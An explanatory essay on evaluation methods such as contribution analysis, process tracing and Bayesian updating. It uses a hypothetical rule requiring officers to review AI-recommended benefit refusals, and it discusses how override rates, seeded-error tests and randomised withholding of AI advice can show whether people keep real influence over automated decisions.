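In the benefits case, let P be the correction of a particular wrongful refusal. A is the review that the rule requires. X is everything else the review needs to work: the file contains the facts that reveal the error, the officer has time to read it, and no manager overturns the reversal. Y includes a successful appeal with the charity's help.

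Saying that A actually caused P on a given occasion requires more. A and X must both have been present, and every package in Y that does not include A must have been absent. If the claimant had already won her appeal when the officer opened the file, the review did not correct the refusal, however carefully the officer read it. The conditions for a contribution claim follow the same logic. An evaluator checks fidelity to find out whether A occurred, tests the assumptions to find out whether X was present, and investigates other explanations to find out whether something in Y was.

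Mackie notes that a "necessary" cause here need only be non-redundant, meaning that the rest of the package would not have been enough without it. Something else might still have taken its place. For example, a second piece of software that rechecked every refusal might have caught the same errors as the officers. A legislature that only wants fewer wrongful refusals could accept that substitute, and might prefer it if it were cheaper. But if the rule is meant to ensure that human judgement affects decisions, the substitute would defeat its purpose.

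*Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) applies the idea to public programmes. An intervention makes a difference if it was a necessary element of a package of causes that together were sufficient for the result. In practice, few packages guarantee a result, so evaluators usually claim only that a package was probably sufficient. Mayne also drew on other accounts of causation, including that of realist evaluation, although he wrote in his last paper on the subject that he had "always found discussions on mechanisms confusing".

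### Tools for testing the story

A theory of change that covers officers, claimants, managers and a software supplier soon becomes too crowded to read. Mayne's solution was to show readers a simple overall theory and nest within it a more detailed one for each pathway, which the evaluator tests. For pathways that depend on people changing their behaviour, *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) recommends COM-B, a model from psychology in which behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. An officer needs to understand the software's output (capability), have time and access to the file (opportunity), and have some reason to disagree with the software (motivation). Training and a smaller caseload would supply the first two, but the officer may still see little point in checking software that is right 90% of the time.

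Delahais and Toulemonde, who reported on five years of using the method, proposed putting the evidence for each link in a table. Nielsen and Lemire give an adapted template with one row for each piece of evidence. In each row, the evaluator records the link the evidence concerns, its source, whether it confirms or refutes the link, which causal package it bears on and how strong it is. A simplified version for the benefits rule, with invented entries, might look like this:

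| Link | Source of evidence | Confirms or refutes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers read the files | Log of how long each file stayed open | Confirms | Weak |
| Officers notice errors | Interviews with officers | Confirms | Weak |
| Officers notice errors | Experts' re-examination of 200 reviewed refusals | Refutes for new recruits, confirms for experienced officers | Strong |
| Reversals stand | Payment records | Confirms | Strong |
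| The software update reduced errors (rival explanation) | Both versions run on the same past claims | Confirms | Strong |

The table makes it harder to ignore evidence that does not fit. Here the interviews and the re-examination conflict on whether officers notice errors, and the evaluator has to explain why she trusts one more than the other. The strength ratings are still her own judgement, so another evaluator should be able to see her reasons for them.

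In 2012, Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal proposed a tool for examining rival explanations called the Relevant Explanation Finder. As Ton and colleagues describe it, the evaluator starts at the design stage by listing competing mechanisms, which could have produced the result in another way, and influencing factors, which help or hinder a mechanism. She then plans how to collect data on each. In the benefits case, the software update is a competing mechanism, and a surge in claims that leaves officers short of time is an influencing factor. Some rival explanations are easy to dismiss. For example, if some of the fall in wrongful refusals came before the charity opened its office, the charity's work cannot explain that part.

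Other rival explanations take far more work. Ton and colleagues warn that evaluators often end up with too many alternative explanations or too few, and can seldom study each as closely as the programme itself. Some explanations emerge only during the study. Biggs and colleagues used a modified Finder to evaluate a health programme in primary schools and found it useful, but suggested simplifying its criteria.

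### Forestry research in the Congo Basin

Delahais and Toulemonde used the method to assess whether research by two international forestry centres, CIFOR and CIRAD, had contributed to sustainable forest management in six countries of the Congo Basin. This would be very hard to test with an experiment, because many other organisations were trying to influence the same forests and nobody could say what the region would have looked like without the research.

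The two evaluators published the study in 2017, and BetterEvaluation summarises it. They interviewed stakeholders to develop a detailed theory of change with five pathways by which research could plausibly have affected forest management. The theory also included the work of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs), so that the evaluators would not credit the centres with every improvement. To test the theory, they drew on 65 interviews and 130 documents, including earlier evaluations, and carried out three case studies. One covered Cameroon, and the other two covered research on forest management and on forest products other than timber.

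They concluded that the centres had contributed most by helping to shape the national management standards, which set out how the regulatory frameworks are put into practice, and the certification criteria for timber companies. Outsiders then examined the argument. A steering group reviewed all the working documents, several researchers reviewed the first case study, and another reviewer went through the main findings, identified questionable points and checked the evidence behind them.

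A funder can use the conclusion to decide which kind of research activity to support, whereas an estimate of the overall effect would not have helped with that decision. The conclusion is most secure near the start of the chain, because a researcher's influence on the wording of a standard leaves drafts, minutes and people who remember the discussions. It is harder to show that the standard then changed what timber companies did in the forest, because that also depends on enforcement, timber prices and much else. The outside reviews give some protection against wishful interpretation, though reviewers may not know what evidence the evaluator failed to collect.

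### What evaluators have written about the method

Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals for articles published between 2001 and 2023. They found 202, excluded 169 that did not explicitly apply or discuss contribution analysis, and added 20 publications by Mayne, which made 53 in all. They sort these into "four (maybe five)" waves:

- The first two waves began with Mayne's papers of 1999 and 2001 and concern performance measurement.
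- In the third wave, Mayne turned the method towards the evaluation of complex programmes.
- The fourth followed a 2010 conference of the European Evaluation Society, which Mayne did not attend, and a 2012 special issue that he edited. Other evaluators then published about 20 articles that applied the method or refined it.
- The possible fifth wave, from around 2017, concerns what justifies a causal claim.

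The boundaries between the waves are loose. For example, the review's text assigns Mayne's 2008 paper to the third wave, but its table of key publications lists it under the second.

Nielsen and Lemire acknowledge that they left out journals in fields such as public health and international development, where many applications appear. Their review is therefore a better guide to how the method developed than to how well evaluators use it. They cite a warning from the evaluator James McDavid that, because the method is popular, some studies are contribution analyses only in name. In response they propose tentative quality standards, modelled on those for realist evaluation. Under these standards an evaluator would, among other things, explain why she chose certain links to test, identify the most important alternative explanations, combine several sources of data and revise the theory in light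 of the results. The field has not yet agreed on such standards, and Nielsen and Lemire think leading practitioners would have to meet to work out the details. For now, someone who commissions a contribution analysis can't rely on the label as a sign of quality.

### Can it say how much?

The people who pay for evaluations often want a number, which standard contribution analysis does not supply. BetterEvaluation lists "To what extent, quantitatively, has the intervention caused the outcome?" among the questions the method is unsuitable for. This limits its use to a legislature. A rule that corrected three refusals out of 1,000 would have contributed to a fall in wrongful refusals, so an evaluator who shows that a rule contributed still has to argue that the contribution was large enough to matter.

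Part of the difficulty is that a cause may work only in combination with others, as part of a causal package. Ton and colleagues discuss CDC, the British government's development finance institution, which tries to attract private investment to poorer countries. Suppose investors would commit £10 million (an invented figure) only if both CDC and a partner took part. Without CDC the money would not have come, so CDC can claim all of it. The partner can claim all of it for the same reason, and the two claims add up to £20 million. One could also argue that neither can claim anything, because neither would have raised any money alone. It is sensible for each to claim part of the money, but the causal facts do not determine how much.

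Where the causes are less tightly bound together, Ton and colleagues think an evaluator can sometimes estimate a plausible range. Their example is an evaluation of the Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia, which supported businesses and the firms that served them. The evaluators linked four sources of evidence, each covering a different part of the theory of change:

- The programme's monitoring data recorded which changes it believed it had brought about.
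- Case studies of the three most significant changes examined whether service providers had improved because of the programme or would have done so anyway. The programme turned out to have improved firms' performance in only some sectors.
- A survey of firms showed that profits grew faster, on average, where firms used the improved services. The evaluators adjusted for region, commodity and several other differences, but could not rule out that the programme had picked better firms to begin with.
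- A model of the Ethiopian economy converted the low and high ends of the survey's estimate into a range for the number of jobs created. The evaluators applied the improvement only to sectors where the case studies had found a clear contribution.

The survey also asked firms how much an indicator had changed and how far the programme had influenced the change. The evaluators combined the two answers into a "contribution score" and used the scores to make a second estimate from only the firms that had received support. For the benefits rule, an evaluator could ask officers how many more errors they now catch and how far the rule has influenced the change. But the answers would depend on how well officers know their own behaviour, and an officer who has stopped checking may not realise it.

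The Ethiopian study only partly answers the objection. Its main estimate came from comparing supported firms with unsupported ones, and contribution analysis is supposed to let evaluators do without such comparisons. Evaluators who need a figure seem to need at least a rough comparison too. Bayesian updating, which some evaluators combine with contribution analysis, measures their confidence that a contribution occurred, not its size.

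### Confirming a favoured story

An evaluator who sets out to verify a theory may find what she expects. The risk is considerable here, because programme staff usually help to write the theory and the evaluator may revise it as she goes. If officers catch few errors but the supplier's software improves, she could revise the theory to claim that the rule works by making the supplier more careful. The revised theory might be true, but the evidence that prompted it cannot also test it. She would need new evidence, such as records showing that the supplier changed its checks in response to the rule. Step 5 lets her look for such records, but none of the six steps requires her to.

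Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, replies that robust theories of change help to avoid bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about a programme's contribution are not central to the claim. He had drawn up twelve criteria for a robust theory, including that it be explicit, logically coherent and measurable. These criteria help because a vague theory can fit almost any evidence, but they cannot rule out a precise theory that is wrong and fits the data as well as the right one would.

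Mayne also argues in the 2019 article that external factors play only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. This is reasonable for a cause that works alongside the rule, such as better software, which does not undo officers' corrections, but less convincing for a cause that would have been enough by itself. If every claimant whose refusal an officer reversed would have won on appeal anyway, the evaluator could confirm each link in the theory and still be wrong to conclude that the rule reduced the number of wrongful refusals.

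People outside the evaluation team can provide more practical safeguards. Ton and colleagues advise evaluators to seek out sceptics, not to force a consensus, and to keep several models if people disagree about how a programme works. Evaluators can also use process tracing tests, which require them to state in advance what evidence would count against a claim.

All this takes time and money. Delahais and Toulemonde, who favour the method, wrote in 2012 that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Evaluators have responded by narrowing the work. Downes and colleagues, who studied the effects of a research institute, merged the first steps and reduced the scope. Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, recommends concentrating on "causal hotspots", the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to challenge. In the benefits case,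 this advice and Weiss's both lead to the same link, whether officers notice errors. A regulator who can afford to study only that link should say openly that the others rest on weaker evidence.

### Contribution analysis and experiments

Cook (2000), in *The false choice between theory‐based evaluation and experimentation*, argues that theory-based evaluation is useful for planning programmes and as an addition to experiments, but cannot replace them. He was writing before Mayne's 2001 article and criticised theory-based evaluation in general, but his reasons also apply to contribution analysis. Several theories can fit the same data. Few theories specify how long each step should take, so when a result is missing, an evaluator may not know whether it is late or will never come. Above all, without a comparison group, the evaluator cannot know what would have happened anyway.

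In *Contribution Analysis*, a critical review of the literature, Budhwani and McDavid (2017) also found difficulties in practice, but they call the approach useful and suggest adaptations to make it more rigorous. Mayne responded to demands for an experiment by arguing that in complex settings the choice is often between a careful argument about contribution and no causal evidence at all. That is a good answer where an experiment is impossible, but it doesn't justify avoiding one that is feasible.

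The benefits agency could run a randomized trial. For a few months, it could send a random half of the recommended refusals to officers for review and let the rest take effect without review, with a quick route of appeal for anyone affected. Comparing wrongful refusals in the two groups would measure the effect of review. The agency could also record how often officers noticed errors and whether their reversals stood, which would show which step limited that effect. If the law requires a review of every refusal, the agency could instead vary officers' training or caseload at random to learn what helps them notice errors.

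Ton takes nearly the opposite view from Cook. In his 2024 article, he proposes that commissioners replace "impact evaluation" with "contribution analysis" in most of their terms of reference. He thinks the older term leads evaluators to attribute short-term results to one programme, when they could be learning how it works together with everything else going on. His example is a Dutch programme that funded NGOs to campaign for policy changes. Many of the NGOs reported how many laws or rules had changed and how many publications they had produced. An official at the Dutch government's evaluation office said he would have preferred to hear how their strategies had evolved, because that would have helped him design the next phase.

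The official's complaint is a good argument against counting outcomes, but not against experiments. An NGO that reports how many laws changed has not compared that number with what would have happened without its campaign, so the figure establishes neither attribution nor contribution. Ton, who teaches a course on contribution analysis, is right that an official can learn little about how to improve a programme from a net effect alone. But a legislature deciding whether the reviews are worth the officers' time also needs at least a rough estimate of the effect's size.

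## How much should one piece of evidence change our confidence in a causal claim?

An evaluator who marks one item of evidence "strong" and another "weak", as in the evidence table for the benefits rule, needs reasons for the marks. Process tracing, a method that grew out of the study of historical events, can supply them. It tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for the traces that the claimed mechanism would leave. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, combined it with contribution analysis because Mayne's method requires evaluators to verify each link but does not specify what kind of evidence would do so. They use process tracing in the last two of his six steps, when the evaluator collects new evidence and revises the contribution story.

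Evidence for a claim is strong if it would be much more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone with a stake in a project will probably praise it whether it succeeded or failed, so their praise is weak evidence of success.

### Four kinds of test

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how likely we are to see it if the claim is true and if it is false. Process tracers use these two probabilities to distinguish four types of test.

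| Test | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Evidence found | Evidence absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoop** | High | Moderate | Claim survives, slightly stronger | Claim probably false |
| **Smoking gun** | Low or moderate | Very low | Claim probably true | Claim slightly weaker |
| **Straw in the wind** | Similar to the next column | Similar to the previous column | Little change | Usually little change |
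| **Doubly decisive** | High | Very low | Claim almost certainly true | Claim almost certainly false |

A claim must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but many false claims pass too. A suspect found holding a smoking gun over the victim is very probably guilty, but most guilty people are never found that way, so a suspect found without a gun may still be guilty.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a new level of confidence. Let C be the claim and E the evidence. P(C) is the prior, meaning the evaluator's confidence before she sees the evidence, and P(E|C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Then

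P(C|E) = P(C) × P(E|C) / [P(C) × P(E|C) + P(not C) × P(E|not C)]

In words, the evaluator considers every way in which she could have come to see this evidence, and works out what share of them involves a true claim. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves her confidence where it was.

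People are bad at judging by instinct how much evidence should change their confidence. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, describes an experiment with two bags of balls, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Participants picked a bag without knowing which it was and drew twelve balls, replacing each one. Those who drew eight red and four blue put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 70% on average, but the correct figure is 97%.

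### Three tests of the review duty

Suppose the evaluator starts out 50% confident that the duty to review refusals reduced wrongful refusals at the benefits agency. She considers three pieces of evidence. All the probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compliance report with a 100% review rate | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
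| Logs showing that officers opened files before deciding | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% | 11% |
| Officers reversing planted errors for reasons the AI never displayed | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% | 38% |

For the compliance report, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

The report is weak evidence, a "straw in the wind", because an agency will almost always produce one whether or not the reviews did any good. A missing report should change our confidence more, because an agency that cannot produce even a report probably has something wrong with its reviews.

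The logs are a hoop test. Officers can hardly have corrected errors in files they did not open, so if the logs show no opened files, the evaluator uses the probabilities of that result (0.05 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false), and her confidence drops to 11%. She should first check that the records are complete. *QUALITATIVE METHODS*, a guide to policy evaluation, advises evaluators who cannot find an expected trace to ask whether they had full access to the record. If the agency deletes its logs after three months, their absence is no evidence against the claim.

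For the third test, the evaluator plants known errors among real cases. If an officer reverses one because of a letter in the file that the software never displayed, she has used her own judgement. This would be rare if reviews were a formality, so finding it is smoking-gun evidence that they are not. But even a useful review process might miss the few planted errors, so a failed test only lowers the evaluator's confidence to 38%.

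A doubly decisive test is harder to find. The randomized trial of reviews described earlier might come close if it were large and well run. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, a positive result would raise her confidence to 98% and a negative one would lower it to 5%.

### The order of the tests

Befani and Mayne use a hypothetical programme to show how an evaluator would arrange such tests. In a region where many girls drop out of school, an organisation trains teachers to support girls better. Two years later girls' test scores have risen. A garment factory that employed girls has also closed, which may have given them more time to study.

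The evaluator begins with hoop tests on every candidate cause because these tests eliminate some causes fairly quickly. If the training contributed, it must have reached many teachers, and girls should rate their teachers as at least neutral. Girls may be afraid to criticise a teacher, so their praise proves little, but widespread complaints would count heavily against the training. If the closure contributed, the factory must have employed many girls, and they must have gained free time instead of moving to other jobs or housework.

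The evaluator then applies smoking gun tests to the remaining causes, starting with the training. No single observation would identify the training as a cause, so the evaluator looks for a detailed sequence: teachers valued the training, they changed their lessons to follow it, girls connect their new interest in school to those particular changes, and parents name better teaching as a reason for the results even when the interviewer words the question to make that answer less likely. Any one of these could have another explanation, but it is much less likely that all four do. If each had a 30% chance of appearing when the training had no effect, and the four were independent, the chance of seeing all four would be under 1% (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008).

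The evaluator next tests the factory's closure in the same way, since confirming one cause does not refute the other. The training led teachers to add a module on what education could do for girls' futures, and girls could absorb it only because the closure had given them time. The two causes therefore belong to the same causal package. A publicity campaign for girls' education may have worked separately.

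The last step tests the whole theory, including all the confirmed causes, against every alternative. Befani and Mayne call this test doubly decisive because it leaves no plausible rival, but they concede that evaluators often won't be able to reach this step. Even those who do can rule out only the rivals they thought of.

### Contribution tracing

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, turned these ideas into a procedure called contribution tracing. The evaluator chooses a specific claim about what the programme contributed, works out which evidence would support or weaken it and how strongly, and designs the data collection around that evidence. She then updates her confidence in the claim with Bayes' rule. The procedure also includes a symbolic "contribution trial" of the claim. Befani and Stedman-Bryce demonstrated contribution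 tracing on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

The labels are easy to misuse. CARE International's *Piloting the Contribution Tracing approach for impact evaluation* (2017) describes a trial of the method on another Ghanaian project, which helped citizens monitor public building works. The claim under test was that this monitoring had made district assemblies more responsive. A senior assembly official confirmed it on video, and the team called the recording "doubly-decisive". But an official has an obvious reason to describe his own assembly as responsive. If he would do so with a probability of 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.60 when it is false, the interview raises confidence from 50% to 61%, no more than the logs do. The evaluators were also project staff, so they had reasons to welcome his answer.

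Rick Davies, an evaluator who commented on Befani and Stedman-Bryce's article after taking a course with them, liked the method's transparency. But he noted that readers who can't follow the calculations have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. He also wondered what happens to the claims that fail.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Doctors can count how often a test comes back positive in patients with and without a disease, but an evaluator of the review duty has no collection of similar agencies in which she knows whether the duty worked. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, accepts that most evaluators will have to rely on judgement. She recommends established ways of questioning experts. Some let the experts discuss their estimates, and others combine separate answers mathematically. Because the estimates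 are explicit, anyone who disagrees can challenge them.

This makes a guess easier to criticise but does not make it accurate. Befani warns that people who favour a claim tend to set both probabilities too low. Underestimating the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false exaggerates the value of finding it, and underestimating the probability of seeing it if the claim is true makes its absence seem harmless.

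The evaluator can improve an estimate by considering the different ways in which the claim could be false. Suppose that, if the review duty did not work, there is a 60% chance that officers opened the files and missed the errors (a theory failure) and a 40% chance that they skipped the reviews (an implementation failure). The logs would show opened files with a probability of 0.90 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The average is

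0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60

which is the figure in the table. It also shows why the logs add so little. They are good at detecting skipped reviews, but officers who open files and miss the errors leave much the same logs as officers who catch them.

The evaluator also needs to justify the prior. Befani suggests 50% for an evaluator who wants the evidence to "speak for itself", but 50% is a substantive assumption if most similar rules have failed. With a prior of 10%, the evidence from the planted errors would raise confidence to 69%, compared with 95% from a prior of 50%.

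### Evidence that is not independent

An evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence if the pieces are independent. Weak evidence then accumulates quickly. Suppose each officer has a 0.6 probability of calling the reviews useful if the claim is true and a 0.4 probability if it is false. One officer calling them useful raises confidence from 50% to 60%, and by Befani's calculation six raise it to 92%. If the six officers agreed at a team meeting on what they would say, their interviews count as only one, and confidence should still be 60%. Befani points out that the risk of such coordination may be greater when the claim is false, because staff with something to hide have more reason to coordinate.

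The textbook way to handle connected pieces of evidence is to estimate how likely each one is given all the earlier ones. Befani finds this mostly impractical, partly because the answer can change with the order in which people consider the evidence. She prefers to treat connected pieces as a single observation, or to discount the later ones by moving the probability of seeing them if the claim is true closer to the probability if it is false. In an evaluation of a campaign to change a fee in Uganda, discounting the later of two related documents changed these probabilities from 0.60 and 0.01 to 0.45 and 0.16. The direction of the discount is sensible, but its size is a convention and isn't based on how the two documents were related.

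It is also easy to overlook that one piece of evidence may depend on another. In her 2021 guide, Befani assesses whether agreements with slaughterhouses reduced deforestation by large ranchers in Brazil. She treats four observations as independent and reaches 97% confidence in the claim. One observation is that the slaughterhouses signed the agreement, and another is that they paid for an information system it required. Having signed, they might well have paid for the system even if ranchers went on clearing forest. If this raises the probability that they would pay when the claim is false from 0.20 to 0.40, confidence falls to 93%. The conclusion still holds, but it might not if the evidence were weaker.

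### Several causes at once

Bayes' rule compares a claim with its opposite, so "the review duty helped" should be tested against "the review duty did not help", not against "the software update helped". The duty and the update may both have helped, and an evaluator who treats them as rivals will wrongly count every sign that the update worked as a sign that the duty did not. In the Brazilian case, Befani tests each cause against its own absence and finds strong support for the slaughterhouse agreements, enforcement operations and restrictions on credit.

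*Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) criticised Bayesian process tracing for lacking clear guidance on how to do it. A reply, *Understanding Bayesianism* (Fairfield, 2021), takes up the problem of hypotheses that can be true together. The evaluator can avoid this problem by writing each hypothesis as a complete combination of causes, so that only one can be true. Suppose she gives a 30% chance each to "duty only", "update only" and "both", and 10% to "neither". She then runs both versions of the software on the same past claims and finds that the new one makes fewer errors. This result has a probability of 0.9 if the update helped and 0.1 if it did not. Her confidence that the update helped rises from 60% to 93%. Her confidence that the duty helped falls only from 60% to 52%, because the update now accounts for some of the improvement she wanted to explain.

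### False precision

The 95% figure here rests on two guesses, even though it looks like a measurement. Readers can also mistake it for the size of an effect, which the method cannot estimate, as IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes.

Befani responds to the worry about precision by using ranges, which evaluators can also express in words such as "high confidence". If the evaluator of the planted errors is willing to say only that the first probability lies between 0.30 and 0.50 and the second between 0.01 and 0.10, her confidence after a positive result lies between 75% and 98%. This range reflects her uncertainty better than the single figure of 95% and is still useful.

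Fairfield (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggests that the numbers can help people find exactly where they disagree. A sceptic might object that officers could catch planted errors while managers overturned their reversals, so that wrongful refusals never fell. The sceptic would then put the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is false at perhaps 0.10 instead of 0.02, and confidence should rise only to 80%. The two sides now know that they disagree about what managers do, and they can check the payment records to see how often a reversal stood.

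## What would show that people still have influence?

An officer who reverses a planted error for her own reasons has clearly influenced that decision. It is harder to tell how much influence officers have over ordinary cases, or whether it is shrinking, because most of the figures an agency collects are only proxies for influence.

### Authority, influence, judgement and the power to take decisions back

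Formal authority can have very little effect. When Poland's public employment services introduced software to profile unemployed people, staff could correct its results. But their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the software, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on how to stop human review from becoming a formality.

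Influence over a decision depends on what would have happened if the person had judged differently. An officer who reads a file and agrees with the software's refusal doesn't change the outcome, but she still has influence if she would have reversed the refusal had she disagreed, and the reversal would have stood. So an evaluator can't measure influence just by counting changed decisions.

A person can also have influence and use it badly. A judge who ignores an accurate risk score keeps control of the decision and may well get it wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that a tool can predict better than judges and still have little practical effect because judges disregard it. An evaluator therefore can't tell who made the final decisions from how accurate they are.

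Over a longer period, it matters whether people can take decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence at a given moment from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. An agency that lets software settle small claims, but keeps trained staff and can switch the software off, can recover the influence it has given up. Another agency might have officers review every claim but be unable to process any without the software. Its officers may have more influence today, but the agency would find it harder to recover that influence once lost.

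### Why adoption figures do not show disempowerment

An adoption figure for the benefits agency would be the same whether officers caught most of the software's errors or almost none. It cannot distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Kulveit and colleagues make that distinction a research priority, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats it for the armed forces. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests combining adoption figures with interviews with the AI's users.

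*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a more elaborate count for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of widely consumed works that people primarily created, and selection is the share of decisions about distribution that people made. Participation reflects how much people deal with one another rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. Each jurisdiction sets its own weights, which add up to 1.

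The first two parts come close to measuring AI adoption, since a director who uses AI to make exactly the film she wanted might lower the production score. The total can also hide a serious loss. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 gets the same 0.6 as a country that scores 0.6 on every part, even though AI systems choose nearly everything people see in the first country.

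### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers reverse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes override frequency among the indicators they could track. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. The Dutch draft calls the rate a starting point for further investigation. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final guidance of July 2025 still includes it.

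Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewer A reverses 100 decisions, 80 of them wrong. Reviewer B reverses 100 at random, so about 10 of them are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hit rate (wrong decisions reversed) | 80 of 100, or 80% | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False-alarm rate (correct decisions reversed) | 20 of 900, or 2.2% | 90 of 900, or 10% |
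| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 180 |

A removes most of the errors, while B leaves the agency with more errors than before. B reverses correct decisions at the same rate as wrong ones.

Whether B has influence depends on how she chose her cases. If she rolled a ten-sided die, she changed 100 decisions without using her judgement, so she had no human influence in the sense used here. If she read each file and sincerely disagreed, she had about as much influence as A and used it badly. The hit and false-alarm rates could be the same either way. To tell the difference, an evaluator could give her the same 1,000 cases again some months later. A die would pick only about 10 of the original 100 a second time, whereas a person with settled but mistaken views would pick many more. B's written reasons would also help show whether she had used her judgement.

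The override rate also depends on the software. If an update leaves only 10 wrong decisions in 1,000 and A works exactly as before, she will reverse 8 of those and 22 correct ones. Her override rate falls from 10% to 3%, although she has lost no influence. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI. A falling rate is a reason to investigate, but without the hit rate nobody can tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers have given up. A high rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS treats a constant need for human correction as a sign that the system is not fit for use.

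### Seeded-error tests

In a real office, nobody knows in advance which 100 decisions are wrong. Experts can re-examine a sample, which is slow, or the agency can run a seeded-error test by planting errors like those described earlier. The Dutch and British regulators both suggest versions of this test, which they call "mystery shopping".

Airports have long tested their screeners with planted threats. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to some images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of the bag images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few planted threats must take extra training. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, covering 728 screeners at one European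 airport over four years.

They first asked how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They split each screener's results into two halves at random and checked whether the people who did well in one half also did well in the other. Reliability runs from 0, where differences between screeners are pure chance, to 1. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a result has consequences for an individual. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long:

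new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many images, or roughly 170. If a benefits officer reads 40 files a day and 3% of them are planted, the officer would need about 83 working days to reach 100 planted files and over 140 to reach 170. An agency could therefore assess its officers as a group much sooner than it could fairly judge an individual officer.

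Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to catch the real items. Their odds of doing so rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in score. However, screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. Planted images are therefore better for ranking screeners, or following them over time, than for estimating how many real threats they miss.

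Part of the gap may come from planted images that look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A benefit claim may be harder to fake than an X-ray of a gun, because its letters, dates and payments have to agree.

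The airport test had other weaknesses. Hit rates rose over the four years, and as they approached 90% the test became worse at distinguishing between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They also could not measure false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected, many of them for reasons such as oversized liquids. This matters because a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. The benefits agency could measure false alarms by also planting refusals that experts have confirmed as correct.

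Planting errors can also change the behaviour it measures. People are less likely to notice things that rarely appear, and airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert. The hit rate therefore comes from people who know that tests are coming, and an office that plants nothing may catch fewer errors. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that such tests focus on failures that somebody expects. They may also miss an institution that responds slowly to the errors its reviewers report, or ignores them for fear of liability. To detect that, the evaluator would have to keep following a planted case after the reviewer reported it, and withdraw it just before it affected anyone.

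### Randomly withholding the AI's advice

Planted errors show whether people resist bad advice. An evaluator can measure how far advice moves people in ordinary cases by withholding it at random and comparing decisions made with and without it. The trial described earlier would instead withhold the human review.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment with a judge who decided whether to release people before trial. The judge received risk scores and a recommendation only in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the advice did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithms alone would have done worse than the judge. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider evidence that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and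 sentencing decisions.

These results suggest that judges still decide for themselves, at least when the AI supplies a score. They are weaker evidence about an officer who has a long queue and software that drafts the whole decision. Accuracy is the wrong measure of influence, because advice that corrected ten decisions and made ten others wrong would change twenty decisions but leave accuracy the same. An evaluator should instead compare the decisions made with and without the advice. Even a large difference would not prove a loss of influence, since the advice may have drawn the judge's attention to a fact that she then weighed for herself.

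### Time per case and unaided work

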